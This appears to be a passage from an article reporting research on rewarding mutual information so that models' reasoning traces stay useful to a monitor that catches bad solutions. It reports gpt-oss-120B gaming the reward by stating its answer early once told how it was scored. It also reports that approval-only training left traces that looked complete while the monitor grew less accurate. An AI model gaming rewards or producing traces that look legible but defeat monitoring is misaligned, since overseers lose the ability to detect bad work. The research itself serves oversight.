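They also use mutual information as a training reward. The reward for a trace is the log probability of the model's own output after that trace, minus the log of that output's average probability over a group of traces for the same prompt. This is a log-probability gain that uses the model's output instead of the reference answer and a group average instead of the no-trace baseline.

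This measure, like other gains, may encourage a model to state its answer early. When gpt-oss-120B was told in its prompt that the evaluator rewarded reasoning that made the answer predictable, the share of traces that stated the answer at least twice rose from 3.8% to 55.1%, and the estimated mutual information rose by about a quarter. Anwar and colleagues do not consider this difference meaningful because deliberate attempts to exploit the reward remained rare.

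In their main experiments, they trained models with 7 billion parameters on tasks where an imperfect test could reward a bad solution. GPT-5.4-mini then rated the traces from 0 to 4 for legibility, meaning how easily a person could follow them, and for coverage, meaning how completely they accounted for the answer. Legibility was above 3.9 in every case, while coverage varied widely:

| Reward in training | Programming | Mathematics | Formal statements |
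|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | 0.81 | 2.13 | 0.98 |
| Task and a monitor's approval | 1.67 | 3.27 | 0.97 |
| Task, approval and mutual information | 2.60 | 3.33 | 2.47 |

The mutual-information reward raised coverage substantially on two of the tasks, but on mathematics coverage rose nearly as much without it. The reward also kept the monitor's accuracy high during training, though less consistently on formal statements. With approval but no mutual-information reward, the monitor became less accurate on all three tasks, even though coverage ratings rose on two of them. A trace can therefore be easy to read and seem more complete while becoming less useful for detecting bad solutions.
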